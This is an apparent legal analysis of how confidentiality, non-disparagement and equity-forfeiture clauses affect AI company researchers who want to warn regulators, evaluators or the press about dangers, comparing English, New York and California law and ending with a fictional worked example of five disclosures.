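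An employee's job can also leave her unprotected. An engineer who comes across an alarming test result while working on something else may not be covered by SB 53, because managing serious risks is not part of her job. Safety staff have the opposite problem under some state laws. Ganz and Koch warn that a company may argue that a researcher who reported a danger was only doing her job, not blowing the whistle.

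Outside evaluators have even weaker protection. SB 53 covers employees. The version of Grassley's bill in the defence amendment would also cover contractors, but AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, warns that the original bill could leave out evaluators hired to test models. Britain has a similar gap. The Act's definition of a worker includes many agency staff and some contractors, but section 43J covers only agreements between a worker and her employer, so it may not apply if an evaluation firm's employee signs an NDA directly with the AI company whose model she is testing.

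None of the American statutes above protects a researcher who goes to the press or an independent safety group. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organisation. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), quotes the researchers' reply that they did not think they had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs". Nolan quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety group and thought there probably should not be one.

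Bullock has a point. A private group has no public duty to guard what it learns, and some of the disputed information reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. But an outside evaluator may be the only organisation that can understand a warning, particularly if no regulator employs comparable experts.

AIWI has published conflicting advice on protecting disclosures to the press. In its suggested amendments to Grassley's bill, AIWI (2026) asks Congress to protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. But Ganz and Koch, in a general guide that AIWI also published, advise against including this in American legislation because it would be unprecedented there. That claim is too strong, because federal employees already have some protection of this kind. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015),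 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off certain flights. A law for AI companies would go further, however, because it would override private contracts.

The restraint of trade doctrine could help some of these people if a company sued them. It does not depend on whether they reported to someone on an official list, and an evaluator can invoke it against a company that never employed her. But it would not have got the OpenAI researchers their jobs back.

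### Silence and the public interest

Whistleblowing laws override contracts because, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* puts it, the public's interest in enforcing the law justifies some interference with freedom of contract. A researcher could argue that the public's interest in avoiding a disaster justifies at least as much interference. The restraint of trade doctrine allows this argument because it requires a restraint to be reasonable in the interests of the public as well as the parties.

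#### A restraint that harms only the public

English courts have almost never struck down a restraint solely because it harmed the public. In *Attorney-General of Australia v Adelaide Steamship* (1913), Lord Parker said that the Privy Council, which heard appeals from the British Empire, knew of no case in which a restraint was reasonable between the parties but a court refused to enforce it because it harmed the public.

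In *Wyatt v Kreglinger and Fernau* (1933), a wool company had promised a retired employee a pension on condition that he stayed out of the wool trade. When it stopped paying, he sued. The Court of Appeal held that the whole arrangement was void, partly because the country would lose the benefit of his work, so he lost the pension. A researcher whose equity depends on her silence could lose her equity in the same way, so she should ask the court to remove only the condition, as the insurance agent did in *Sadler*.

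In *Hensman v Traill* (1980), a judge refused to enforce a family doctor's promise not to practise near his former partners, partly because it conflicted with the public's interest in the National Health Service. The Court of Appeal overruled that decision in *Kerr v Morris* (1987).

American courts have been a little more willing to protect patients. In *Iredell Digestive Disease Clinic v. Petrozza* (1988), a North Carolina appeal court refused to stop a specialist from working near his old clinic, because his departure would have left the area with too few doctors in his specialty. The court put the serious risk to public health above the clinic's contract. A researcher could argue that withholding a warning is at least as dangerous as leaving an area short of doctors.

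The argument still has some value, even though these cases are rare. A restraint that harms the public is usually also wider than the employer needs, so judges can reject it without ruling on the public interest. In *Neville*, the case about the land magazine, the court relied on both grounds. The specimen clauses are so wide that a court would probably rely on both to reject them too. In *Denson*, the harm to the public from suppressed speech was one of several reasons the court rejected the campaign's non-disclosure clause.

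A researcher would need to rely on the public interest alone only if the clause were otherwise reasonable. Suppose it covers only trade secrets, and she wants to publish the results of a dangerous-capability test on an unreleased model. The company has a legitimate interest and the clause is narrow, so she would have to prove that it is still contrary to the public interest.

Her first difficulty is that courts judge a restraint as of the date of signing, when neither side knew about the test. She could reply that a lifelong promise with no exception for danger was always likely to suppress a warning eventually, but the company would point out that section 43J already supplied an exception. Her second difficulty is that Parliament has set conditions for when a worker may go to the press, and a judge may be reluctant to let her avoid them by relying on the common law. This second objection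 is not conclusive, because the Act does not abolish other defences.

Voiding the clause is also too broad a remedy. If a court held the trade secrets clause void because it covered an alarming test result, the clause would no longer protect the model's weights either. The implied duty of confidentiality would still protect them, but a judge would have little reason to void the clause if another defence allowed disclosure of the test result alone.

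#### The defence to a claim for breach of confidence

English law has had such a defence since *Gartside v Outram* (1856). A firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from disclosing its business dealings. He alleged that the firm had been defrauding its customers. The judge held that the clerk would have a defence if he proved the fraud, because an employer cannot bind an employee to keep a fraud secret. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1967), the Court of Appeal extended the principle beyond crime and fraud to other misconduct that ought to be disclosed in the public interest.

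*Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984) went further and is the most useful case for AI staff. Lion made a device that the police used to measure alcohol on drivers' breath. Two former employees gave a newspaper confidential internal documents that cast doubt on its accuracy. The Court of Appeal weighed the public interest in knowing about the problem against the public interest in keeping confidences, and allowed publication because inaccurate readings could lead to the conviction of innocent drivers. The defence did not depend on showing that Lion had done anything wrong.

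The company's private doubts about its breath-testing device in *Lion Laboratories* closely resemble an AI company's unpublished safety results. If a released model failed tests that the public would reasonably expect it to pass, a former researcher could rely on the case even if the company had broken no law. She could rely on what the tests showed, whereas a challenge to the clause as a restraint depends on what the parties expected when she signed. She also would not have to show that the clause affects her trade, and the court could protect her warning while keeping the company's other secrets confidential.

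It also matters who receives the disclosure. In *Francome v Mirror Group Newspapers* (1984), a newspaper had obtained tapes of a jockey's telephone calls that other people had recorded illegally. The tapes supposedly showed him breaking the rules of racing. The Court of Appeal stopped the newspaper from publishing them before trial because it could take any evidence of wrongdoing to the police or the Jockey Club. An AI company would argue that a researcher should likewise have gone to an MP or a regulator. Her best reply would be that they lacked the expertise to act, or that she had tried them and nothing had happened.

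The defence also requires more than a sincere fear. A judge balancing the interests would consider how strong the evidence was and how much she needed to disclose. An unreleased model is a harder case than Lion's device, because the company can say that it is still fixing the faults and that nobody outside is yet at risk. That argument would be much weaker if the company was about to release the model anyway or was already using it internally in ways that endangered other people.

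The defence does not directly apply to a claim under a non-disparagement clause, because someone who criticises a published safety report does not disclose confidential information. She would have to challenge the clause as a restraint of trade or rely on her freedom of expression.

#### The American balancing test

Section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is more flexible than the restraint doctrine. A court applying Section 178 should refuse to enforce a term if legislation makes the term unenforceable, or if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. The researcher does not have to show that the term restrains trade.

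In favour of enforcement, the court considers the parties' justified expectations, any forfeiture that refusal would cause, and any special public interest in the term. Against it, the court considers how strongly legislation and earlier decisions support the policy, whether refusal would further that policy, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly it was connected with the term.

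American courts have used public policy to protect communication with the authorities. In *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996), the First Circuit upheld an order barring Astra from using settlement agreements to stop employees from talking to the federal agency investigating sexual harassment at the company. In *Cosby v. American Media* (2016), a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that a confidential settlement could not stop people from voluntarily giving the police information about crimes.

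Both cases concerned suspected breaches of the law, so a researcher warning about a danger that broke no law would be asking a court to extend them. SB 53 would help her because it shows that state policy favors reporting some dangers to the government even when no company has acted illegally. An engineer whose job falls outside the statute's definition could argue that her report to the attorney general serves the same policy. The company would answer that the legislature chose whom to protect and left her out, but it would struggle to explain why its interest in silence is stronger when an engineer notices the danger than when a safety researcher does.

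If an employee went to a newspaper instead of a regulator, SB 53 would help the company more than it helped her. California lawmakers left the press off the list of who should receive these warnings, so a judge would have difficulty finding a policy in the statute that "clearly" outweighs her promise. She would have to rely on how grave the danger was, how little she had disclosed and whether the authorities had already ignored her.

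## Who decides, and what a doubtful clause can still cost

A former researcher may have a good argument that her clause is void but never get to put it to a judge. Her contract may specify the law of a place that enforces such clauses, or require every dispute to go to a private arbitrator. The company may also hold her equity, so she has to sue to get it back. The specimen contract specifies neither a governing law nor arbitration, but many American agreements specify both.

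### Which law applies

An employee who lives and works in London under an English contract is in the simplest position, because an English judge will apply English law. Her equity is more complicated, since it usually comes from the American parent company under a separate document that specifies the law and courts of an American state.

English courts have sometimes protected employees from being sued abroad under such documents. In *Petter v EMC* (2015), a senior employee in England held stock awards from his employer's American parent under terms that chose Massachusetts law and courts. He left for a competitor, and the parent sued him in Massachusetts. The Court of Appeal ordered the parent to stop, because European rules then in force gave him the right to be sued only where he lived. A British statute now contains a similar rule.

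That settles where the case is heard, but the English judge might still have to apply the foreign law. In *Duarte v Black & Decker* (2007), an executive in England had accepted restrictive covenants in an incentive plan that chose Maryland law. The High Court held that the English rules on restraint of trade did not automatically override that choice. It found the covenants unenforceable under Maryland law anyway, and added that it would have refused on public policy grounds to enforce a covenant that English law would not allow. That last point was not necessary to the decision, so a company could dispute it. Staff can rely more safely on the whistleblowing rules, because the Employment Rights Act applies whichever law the contract chooses.

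#### Employees in California

Under section 925 of California's Labor Code, an employer may not require people who mainly live and work in the state to agree, as a condition of employment, to bring a California dispute elsewhere or give up the protection of California law. An employee can have such a term set aside and recover her legal fees. The section does not apply if her own lawyer helped negotiate the term. In *NuVasive v Miles* (2018), a Delaware judge relied on that exception to apply Delaware law to a California executive's non-compete. A company might also argue that the section does not cover the terms of an optional grant of shares, because the grant was never a condition of employment.

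Since 2024, section 16600.5 of the Business and Professions Code has barred anyone from enforcing a contract that California's ban on restraints makes void, wherever and whenever the employee signed it. The employee can sue an employer that tries to enforce it. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could invoke this section, but only if her promise of silence restrained her from practicing her profession.

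Courts outside California do not have to follow its law on employee restraints. Michael Hermalyn left the betting company DraftKings for a competitor and moved to Los Angeles. In *DraftKings v Hermalyn* (2024), the First Circuit applied Massachusetts law, as his contract required, and upheld an injunction that stopped him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. The result can therefore depend on who sues first and where.

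### Arbitration

An arbitrator is a private decision-maker whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. British employment contracts rarely require arbitration, and the Employment Rights Act generally voids terms that keep a worker out of an employment tribunal. American employers widely use arbitration agreements, and federal law makes most of them binding.

An arbitration clause can stop a court from deciding a restraint of trade defence. In *Nitro-Lift v Howard* (2012), two workers who had left an oilfield services company persuaded Oklahoma's highest court that their non-competes were void under state law. The US Supreme Court threw out that ruling without deciding whether it was correct, because the workers had agreed to arbitrate and only the arbitrator could decide whether the non-competes were valid.

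An arbitrator's mistake of law is hard to correct. Under the federal rule, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised it in an unrelated case, a court "must" confirm an award unless one of a few exceptions applies. The exceptions include corruption and arbitrators exceeding their powers, but not ordinary mistakes of law. Some state courts will also refuse to enforce an award that violates a clear public policy. Brown, the computerised trader, won his California case on that ground after an arbitrator had ruled for his employer.

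#### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company, now called Meta, fired her in August 2017. She then signed a severance agreement with an arbitration clause and a promise not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta or its executives. Meta made a similar promise about her. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, writes that she signed at the start of her employment, but according to the court papers she signed at the end.

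Wynn-Williams and Meta disagree about how freely she signed. In *Complaint*, Wynn-Williams (2026) alleges that Meta would not let her claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses or keep her family's health cover unless she signed. Meta points to the money she accepted, which Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* puts at $780,000.

In March 2025 Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's leaders of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government. Meta applied for emergency arbitration four days before publication. Her *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says she missed the hearing and alleges that Meta sent notice to an email address she no longer used. On 12 March the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and criticizing Meta, and to retract earlier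 criticism where she could. He had no power over her publisher, Macmillan, which kept selling the book. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order did not refer to the book's claims.

*Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a statement in which Meta called the book "divorced from reality" and said an arbitrator had already ruled that it broke the agreement. Meta's account of the ruling overstates the order, because an emergency arbitrator considers who is likely to win. A second arbitrator, whom the parties did not have until May 2025, makes the final decision.

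The order also affected what she could tell politicians. According to her motion, the emergency arbitrator refused on 31 March to lift it and suggested that she could not hold informal discussions with legislators in the United States or Europe, since they might repeat her allegations in public. She testified before a Senate subcommittee nine days later. The remark about informal discussions should worry AI researchers, because legislators will often want to hear a researcher's evidence privately before deciding whether to call a hearing.

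Meta is claiming $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause, plus her profits from the breaches. It has separately asked for $1,500 for each alleged violation of the emergency order. According to the motion, the second arbitrator warned her that she would violate the order by choosing to appear at any event where she should know that her book would be on sale and that her presence would probably encourage sales. In May 2026 she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. Meta asked for further penalties, citing press reports that sales had risen afterwards.

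Most of these details come from her side's court papers. Meta's best argument is that a senior executive took a large sum, promised in return not to criticise the company and to arbitrate any dispute, and then published a book attacking it. The Australian court in *van Onselen* held a journalist to a similar bargain. Meta's argument supports enforcing her promise, but it does not justify penalising her for sitting on a stage without speaking.

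She sued Meta in a California federal court in June 2026, and the judge heard argument in August. The full arbitration hearing was due in October. Bot Mutiny, citing *The Guardian*, reported on 27 November that the emergency order, which the arbitrator had made more than 20 months earlier, still prevented her from discussing the book.

One of her main arguments would not be available to an AI researcher. It relies on a 2022 federal law that lets people whose case relates to sexual harassment avoid an arbitration clause they signed before the dispute arose. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025) describes another former Meta employee who had to arbitrate because his lawsuit did not adequately allege sexual harassment. Senator Grassley's bill would give AI whistleblowers a similar exception.

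Wynn-Williams lives in Britain, so Meta would need an English court's help to collect any award there. English courts normally enforce foreign awards, but the Arbitration Act 1996 lets them refuse on public policy grounds. A London researcher could argue that an award for breaking an unreasonable restraint is contrary to public policy, but could not count on winning, because judges use that exception sparingly.

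#### The award against Jessica Denson

Denson did get an arbitration award set aside, though it took her more than a year. An arbitrator had found that she broke the Trump campaign's clauses and ordered her to pay nearly $50,000 of the campaign's legal fees. A New York appeal court set the award aside in February 2020, and a federal judge declared the clauses invalid in 2021.

The New York Appellate Digest's *ARBITRATOR'S AWARD IN FAVOR OF DONALD J TRUMP FOR PRESIDENT INC VACATED* gives two grounds for vacating the award. First, the arbitrator had treated allegations in her federal lawsuit as a disclosure of confidential information, which violated public policy because she could not have challenged the agreement in court without describing the facts. Second, he exceeded his powers by penalising her for tweets and fundraising posts that were outside the campaign's original demand for arbitration.

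The first ground would help a researcher who describes a safety problem in a lawsuit over her dismissal, but not if she gave the same information to a newspaper. The second ground depended on how the campaign had worded its demand, and another company could word its demand more broadly.

### Losing equity for speaking

A company that controls a former employee's equity can cancel her shares without going to an arbitrator or a court, and wait for her to sue. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers gave the company that power over people who had already earned their equity. The company might defend such a term by arguing that it doesn't restrain anyone, because she can still say whatever she likes if she gives up the equity.

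#### English law

The employee's best answer to that argument is *Turner & Ors v Commonwealth & British Minerals Ltd*, a 1999 decision of the England and Wales Court of Appeal. A mining company had agreed to pay Turner, a departing executive, an extra £100,000, which he would forfeit if he broke any of several promises, including a 12-month non-compete. The company refused to pay him or a colleague with a similar agreement, alleging that their new business in Central Asia broke the non-compete.

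Only money was at stake, but the court still required the company to justify the non-compete as a restraint of trade. The extra payment and the executives' legal advice counted in the company's favour but did not remove that burden. The court read the non-compete narrowly and found it reasonable. On that reading the two men had not broken it, so they kept their money.

Turner had also promised, with no end date, not to say anything that might harm the company's reputation. Nobody asked the court to test that promise as a restraint, so *Turner* leaves open whether the doctrine covers speech. The case does show that a company cannot escape the doctrine by using forfeiture instead of an injunction.

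The company would rely on *Steel v Spencer Road* (2023). Steel, who worked for an executive search firm, received a £187,500 bonus in January 2022. His contract required him to repay it if he gave notice within three months, and he gave notice in February. The High Court held that the repayment term was not a restraint of trade.

*Steel* is a poor comparison for OpenAI's papers. Steel had to repay because he left too soon, whatever job he took next. A researcher who forfeits equity for criticising her old company loses it because of what she does after leaving, perhaps many years later. She is closer to Wyatt, the retired wool company employee who would lose his pension if he went back into the trade. If a promise of silence would restrain an independent evaluator's work, an English court should treat a forfeiture that has the same effect in the same way.

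The researcher cannot lose her equity under clause 4 of the specimen contract if the promise is void. Even if the promise is valid, English courts will not enforce a penalty, which the Supreme Court defined in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015) as a detriment out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. Taking millions of pounds for one mildly critical remark looks like a penalty. But in *Makdessi* the court upheld terms under which the seller of a business lost very large sums for competing with it, and the rule applies only to consequences of a breach. A company could try to avoid the rule by making continued silence a condition of keeping the equity, so that she breaks no promise by speaking.

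#### New York, Delaware and California

New York's employee choice doctrine is more favourable to companies. If an employee resigns and then competes, a court will enforce the loss of her deferred pay without asking whether the restriction is reasonable, on the theory that she chose between the money and the new job. The doctrine does not apply if the company dismissed her without cause. An employee who resigned because the company made her job intolerable can argue that it does not apply to her either, but she would have to prove that she was forced out.

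Delaware went further in 2024. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v Ainslie*, a financial firm had withheld payments from former partners who went to work for competitors. The Court of Chancery applied the reasonableness test and ruled for the partners, but the state's Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that a forfeiture does not stop anyone from working, so courts should normally enforce it like any other contract term. Unconscionable terms and bad faith remain exceptions.

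That December, in *LKQ v Rutledge*, the same court extended the rule beyond partnerships. Rutledge, a plant manager at a car parts company, had received stock on the condition that he give it up, or repay what he had made from selling it, if he joined a competitor soon after leaving. He was much more like the ordinary staff who receive equity from AI companies than like a wealthy partner.

California's courts reject this distinction between forbidding work for a competitor and imposing a financial penalty for it. In *Muggill v Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a term that ended a retired employee's pension when he joined a competitor. A researcher in San Francisco therefore has a strong reason to make sure California law governs her equity agreement.

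#### Does the Delaware rule cover speech?

Both Delaware cases concerned people who had gone to work for competitors. A company would argue that the rule applies even more clearly to speech. For centuries, courts have protected people's freedom to work, and if an employee can agree to lose money for using that freedom, she can presumably agree to lose money for criticising her old employer.

The researcher can fairly reply that someone who joins a competitor usually gets a salary, and sometimes compensation for what he has given up, so he has a real choice. A researcher who warns the public generally gets nothing for it, so the prospect of losing most of her family's wealth works much like a ban on speaking. The public also loses more when she stays silent, because another manager can run a car parts plant, but perhaps nobody else will describe what happened inside the laboratory.

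These are arguments for changing or limiting the rule, and a Delaware judge who takes freedom of contract seriously might leave that to the legislature. Such a judge would probably enforce a clear condition that the researcher accepted when she received the equity, at least when the breach was criticism in the press. But taking away her equity for reporting a possible securities offence to the SEC would impede the report, which Rule 21F-17 forbids.

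A condition that first appears in exit papers is also easier to challenge than one accepted earlier, as the partners in *Cantor Fitzgerald* accepted theirs in the partnership agreement. An employee whose equity has already vested can argue that she got nothing new for her silence and that threatening to take the equity was economic duress.

### What each side can ask for

A company that sues will usually want an injunction first. If a judge grants one, breaking it is contempt of court, so a researcher who could have risked a claim for damages may have to stop speaking. Damages are often harder to obtain, because the company has to prove its loss and would struggle to show how many customers left over one interview about safety testing.

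Disclosing confidential information can cost more. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court said that a judge may sometimes award what the defendant would have paid for permission, if the breach took something valuable such as a secret. Judges can't normally use this measure for a broken non-compete, and probably couldn't for disparagement. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords made a former spy forfeit the royalties from a memoir that broke his promise of secrecy. The judges regarded the case as exceptional, but it could matter to a researcher writing a book.

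If a contract sets a fixed sum for each breach, such as Meta's $50,000, the company does not have to prove any loss. English judges would test the sum under the rule on penalties. California judges ask whether the sum was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it.

Legal costs may frighten an employee more than damages. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers unless a statute or contract provides otherwise, so legal fees can ruin even a researcher who wins.

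She can also sue before speaking and ask for a declaration that the clause is unenforceable. Denson got one, and Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026) lists a declaration among the remedies Wynn-Williams is seeking. A declaration would let a researcher speak without risking her equity on a lawyer's opinion. But she has to pay for the lawsuit first, and the company may prefer to keep the question unanswered. A union or a charity could make this much more practical by funding one test case for many employees.

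### Void clauses that people obey

Most people never get as far as a lawsuit. The best evidence of what they do instead comes from research on non-competes. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a 2014 survey of about 11,500 American workers to compare those who had signed non-competes with those who had not, both in states that enforce the clauses and in states, such as California, that do not.

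In both groups of states, workers with non-competes changed jobs less often and were less likely to go to a competitor. They looked for work and received offers at about the same rate as other workers, and the difference arose when they decided whether to accept. Even where the clause was void, workers often gave it as an important reason for turning a competitor down, especially if they expected a lawsuit.

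The survey cannot prove that the clauses caused all of this, because employers may impose them on people who differ in other ways. Workers' own explanations make it less likely that the link is purely a statistical accident.

Prescott and Starr found in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024) that about 70 per cent of workers with unenforceable non-competes believed a court would enforce them. Telling workers what the law in their state was changed many people's beliefs and made them more willing to consider working for a competitor, but some still took the void clause into account.

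That last finding matters for Google's staff because it suggests that telling employees they can ignore a clause is less effective than deleting it. They may reasonably fear the cost of a lawsuit even if they would win, or feel that they should keep a promise. California apparently thought notice was still worthwhile, since it required employers to tell workers by February 2024 that their non-competes were void.

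Both of these studies were about non-competes. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, studies NDAs directly. It compares reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers, from before and after California, Illinois and New Jersey stopped NDAs from concealing unlawful conduct at work. Ratings fell after the laws changed, particularly in industries where NDAs are common, which suggests that the agreements had been keeping bad reviews off the site.

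Glassdoor reviewers are mostly anonymous, and few of them risk losing a fortune. An AI safety researcher may be one of five people who saw a particular test result, so her former employer could easily work out who had talked.

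## A worked example: one contract and five disclosures

A researcher spent three years testing models for dangerous capabilities at an AI company. She signed the specimen contract when she joined. She has now resigned, with $2 million of vested equity, to work for a non-profit that publishes assessments of AI models. In her last test, an unreleased model gave volunteers with no scientific training usable help in making a pathogen. She warned her manager in writing and got no answer, and the company still plans to release the model in two months. The researcher, the company and the test are fictional. She is considering five disclosures:

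- (a) She gives a rival company the details of a training method.
- (b) She gives the full test results to a government AI institute.
- (c) She gives the same results to an official body that a whistleblowing statute covers.
- (d) She gives the same results to a newspaper.
- (e) She writes a blog post saying that the company's managers ignore safety, without using any internal information.

Suppose she worked in London, New York or San Francisco, and local law governs both her contract and her equity. In England, the institute is the AI Security Institute, assuming it is still not a prescribed person, and the official body is the health secretary. In the United States, the institute is a federal one that does similar work. The official body is the attorney general in California and the Department of Financial Services in New York. A new office there will oversee the largest AI developers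 from 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The company has trained models large enough for California's SB 53 to apply.

### Whether the clauses survive

The restraint test and severance depend on the contract and her work, not on what she later discloses, so one set of answers covers all five disclosures. In both tables below, high confidence means a contrary ruling would be surprising, medium means the losing side has a respectable argument, and low means a lawyer could reasonably advise either way.

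| Question | England | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does clause 1 pass the restraint test? | No (medium) | No (medium) | No, because it works as a non-compete (low) |
| Can a court save part of clause 1? | Probably not (medium) | Probably not (medium) | No (high) |
| Does clause 2 pass the restraint test? | No, if she works as an evaluator (medium) | The test probably does not apply, so the clause stands (medium) | No, if it substantially restrains her work (low) |
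| Can a court save part of clause 2? | Probably not (medium) | It would not need to | No (high) |

The English answers follow *P14* and *Neville*. In *P14*, the judge considered a lifelong confidentiality clause probably void and would not shorten it. In *Neville*, a promise of silence restrained a magazine's trade. The New York answers follow *Denson v. Trump*, where the confidentiality clause failed the restraint test, but the employee had not shown that the test applied to the non-disparagement clause.

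California is the least predictable of the three. In *Brown*, the court held a confidentiality clause void because it would have kept a trader out of his field. Hecht and Koorn explain in *The (Less-Than-Golden) State of Confidentiality Provisions in California* that courts have since disagreed about how far that reasoning goes. In March 2025, a federal judge held in *3D Systems v Wynne* that an employer could not stop former staff from using confidential information that was not a trade secret. Less than a month later, another federal judge upheld a broad confidentiality clause in *Olson v World Financial Group*. Some judges also ask the employee to explain which information she cannot use and how that affects her ability to compete.

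The researcher could answer that question well, because clause 1 would stop her from discussing with her new colleagues anything she learned about testing the company's models. The clause is also broader than the one in *Olson*, which covered only confidential information and trade secrets. She would probably win, but a judge who wanted to uphold the clause could find authority for doing so.

If clause 1 is void in California, the company is unlikely to be able to enforce any part of it. The state's courts will rewrite a contract to correct a mistake but not to save an illegal term, according to the National Law Review's *California Non-Compete Law Renders Surgeon Settlement Agreement Unenforceable*. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) adds that they refuse even if the parties agreed that a court should save as much of the clause as possible.

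### The five disclosures

A warning about a dangerous model usually reveals information about the company and disparages it, so the test results fall under both the confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. None of the five disclosures mentions the agreement, so clause 3 does not matter here. Under clause 4, she forfeits her equity for any breach.

| Disclosure | Clauses engaged | Duty left if they are void | England | New York | California |
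|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Training method, to a rival | 1 | To keep trade secrets | No statute helps; she loses (high) | No statute helps; she loses (high) | No statute helps; she loses (high) |
| (b) Test results, to an AI institute | 1 and 2 | To keep trade secrets, which the results may be | A statute probably voids the clauses; she wins (medium) | A statute bars retaliation; she wins (medium) | A statute probably overrides the clauses; she wins (medium) |
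| (c) Test results, to an official body | 1 and 2 | As in (b) | A statute voids the clauses; she wins (high) | A statute bars retaliation; she wins (medium) | A statute probably overrides the clauses; she wins (medium) |
| (d) Test results, to a newspaper | 1 and 2 | As in (b) | A statute may void the clauses; she wins (low) | No statute helps; she loses (medium) | No statute helps; she loses (low) |
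| (e) Critical blog post | 2 | Not to defame the company | No statute helps, but clause 2 is void; she wins (medium) | No statute helps and clause 2 stands; she loses (medium) | No statute helps, but clause 2 may be void; she wins (low) |

Giving a rival the training method is the easy case. Even if clause 1 is void, trade secret law protects the method, and no public interest justifies disclosing it.

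### Telling the AI institute

#### England

Because the AI Security Institute is not a prescribed person, the Employment Rights Act applies the same conditions to this report as to a newspaper interview. She probably still meets them, because she has already told her employer, she isn't acting for gain, and it's reasonable to take alarming results to civil servants whose job is to test models and who can keep the results confidential.

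The company could object that she should have gone to the health secretary, who is on the list. She could reply that the health department would probably have had to ask the institute what the results meant. She can avoid the argument by sending the results to the health secretary or an MP and asking for the institute's opinion.

If a court decided that the Act did not protect her, she could still argue that clause 1 is void. The company would then rely on her duty to keep trade secrets, and she would answer with *Lion Laboratories*, where the court allowed a newspaper to publish leaked doubts about a breath-testing device. A confidential report to government experts is easier to defend than a newspaper story.

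#### New York

New York's law on AI developers, the RAISE Act, had its own whistleblower section, which covered contractors as well as employees. Cooley reports that lawmakers removed that section in March 2026, so the researcher has to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects whistleblowers in every industry.

Section 740, in the text published by FindLaw, fits her case quite well. It covers former employees who tell any federal, state or local agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. An employee must normally give her employer a chance to correct the problem first, which she did by warning her manager.

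The weakness is that section 740 forbids retaliation but does not expressly void contracts. It defines retaliation to include penalising a former employee, and cancelling $2 million of equity because she reported a danger fits that definition. A lawsuit for breach of contract fits less clearly, though a judge would have good reason to find that enforcing the contract against her would violate public policy.

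#### California

SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general or "a federal authority". A company might argue that a research institute with no power to regulate is not an authority. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If the phrase covered only bodies with that jurisdiction, it would protect no reports to federal bodies, so the wider reading is better.

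Her resignation is a bigger problem, and it also affects her report to the attorney general. The section that SB 53 added to California's Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects a "covered employee" and does not mention former employees, though New York's statute does mention them. The company could argue that she lost her protection on her last day. She could reply that the section forbids a company to enforce a contract that prevents covered employees from reporting, and that her contract binds current and former staff in the same words. Her reading fits the law's purpose, but no court appears to have settled the point.

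She would be safer if she could also report a breach of the law. If the company's published safety framework promised not to release a model with results like these, a decision to release it anyway could violate SB 53. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials would then apply to a confidential report. Neither state's statute covers reports to foreign governments, so a researcher in San Francisco who sent the results to the AI Security Institute in London would have neither protection.

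### Telling a newspaper

In England, a newspaper interview must meet the same statutory conditions as the report to the institute, but she would find it harder to show that the interview was reasonable. The company would ask why she did not go to the health secretary first. With the release two months away, she could answer that the danger was exceptionally serious and that publicity was the quickest way to stop it. A tribunal might accept this answer if she had left out the scores and the testing methods. It would be less sympathetic if the newspaper had printed enough to help a rival or someone trying to make the pathogen.

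If the Act did not protect her, she could lose the lawsuit and still keep her equity. A judge might hold clauses 1 and 2 void but grant an injunction because the results were trade secrets. She would then have broken only the implied duty, which clause 4 may not cover.

In New York, she could be liable even if she told the press only that the model failed a biological weapons test. That statement might reveal no trade secret, but it would disparage the company, and clause 2 is probably enforceable there. In California, she would have a reasonable chance of defending the same statement, because both clauses may be void. She would probably lose if she handed over the full results, since SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press and trade secret law would still apply.

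In all three places she would do better to report to an official body first and wait as long as the release date allows. If that body did nothing, she would have a much better reason for going to the press.

### The blog post

The blog post contains the least information of the five disclosures, yet the whistleblowing statutes do not protect it. "Managers ignore safety" is too vague to qualify under *Kilraine*. Adding facts about a particular test would strengthen her claim to protection under the Act, but she would then be disclosing internal information and would have to justify making it public.

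In England, her new job probably protects her, because clause 2 restrains her trade as an evaluator and the company would struggle to justify that restraint. If she had become a software engineer at a bank, she would probably have to rely on her freedom of expression.

Her job would help her in California too. In *Golden* (2018), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a doctor's settlement agreement, holding that the state's ban on restraints applies to any substantial restraint on a person's work. But a ban on criticism restricts her work less directly than a ban on taking certain jobs, so she might still lose.

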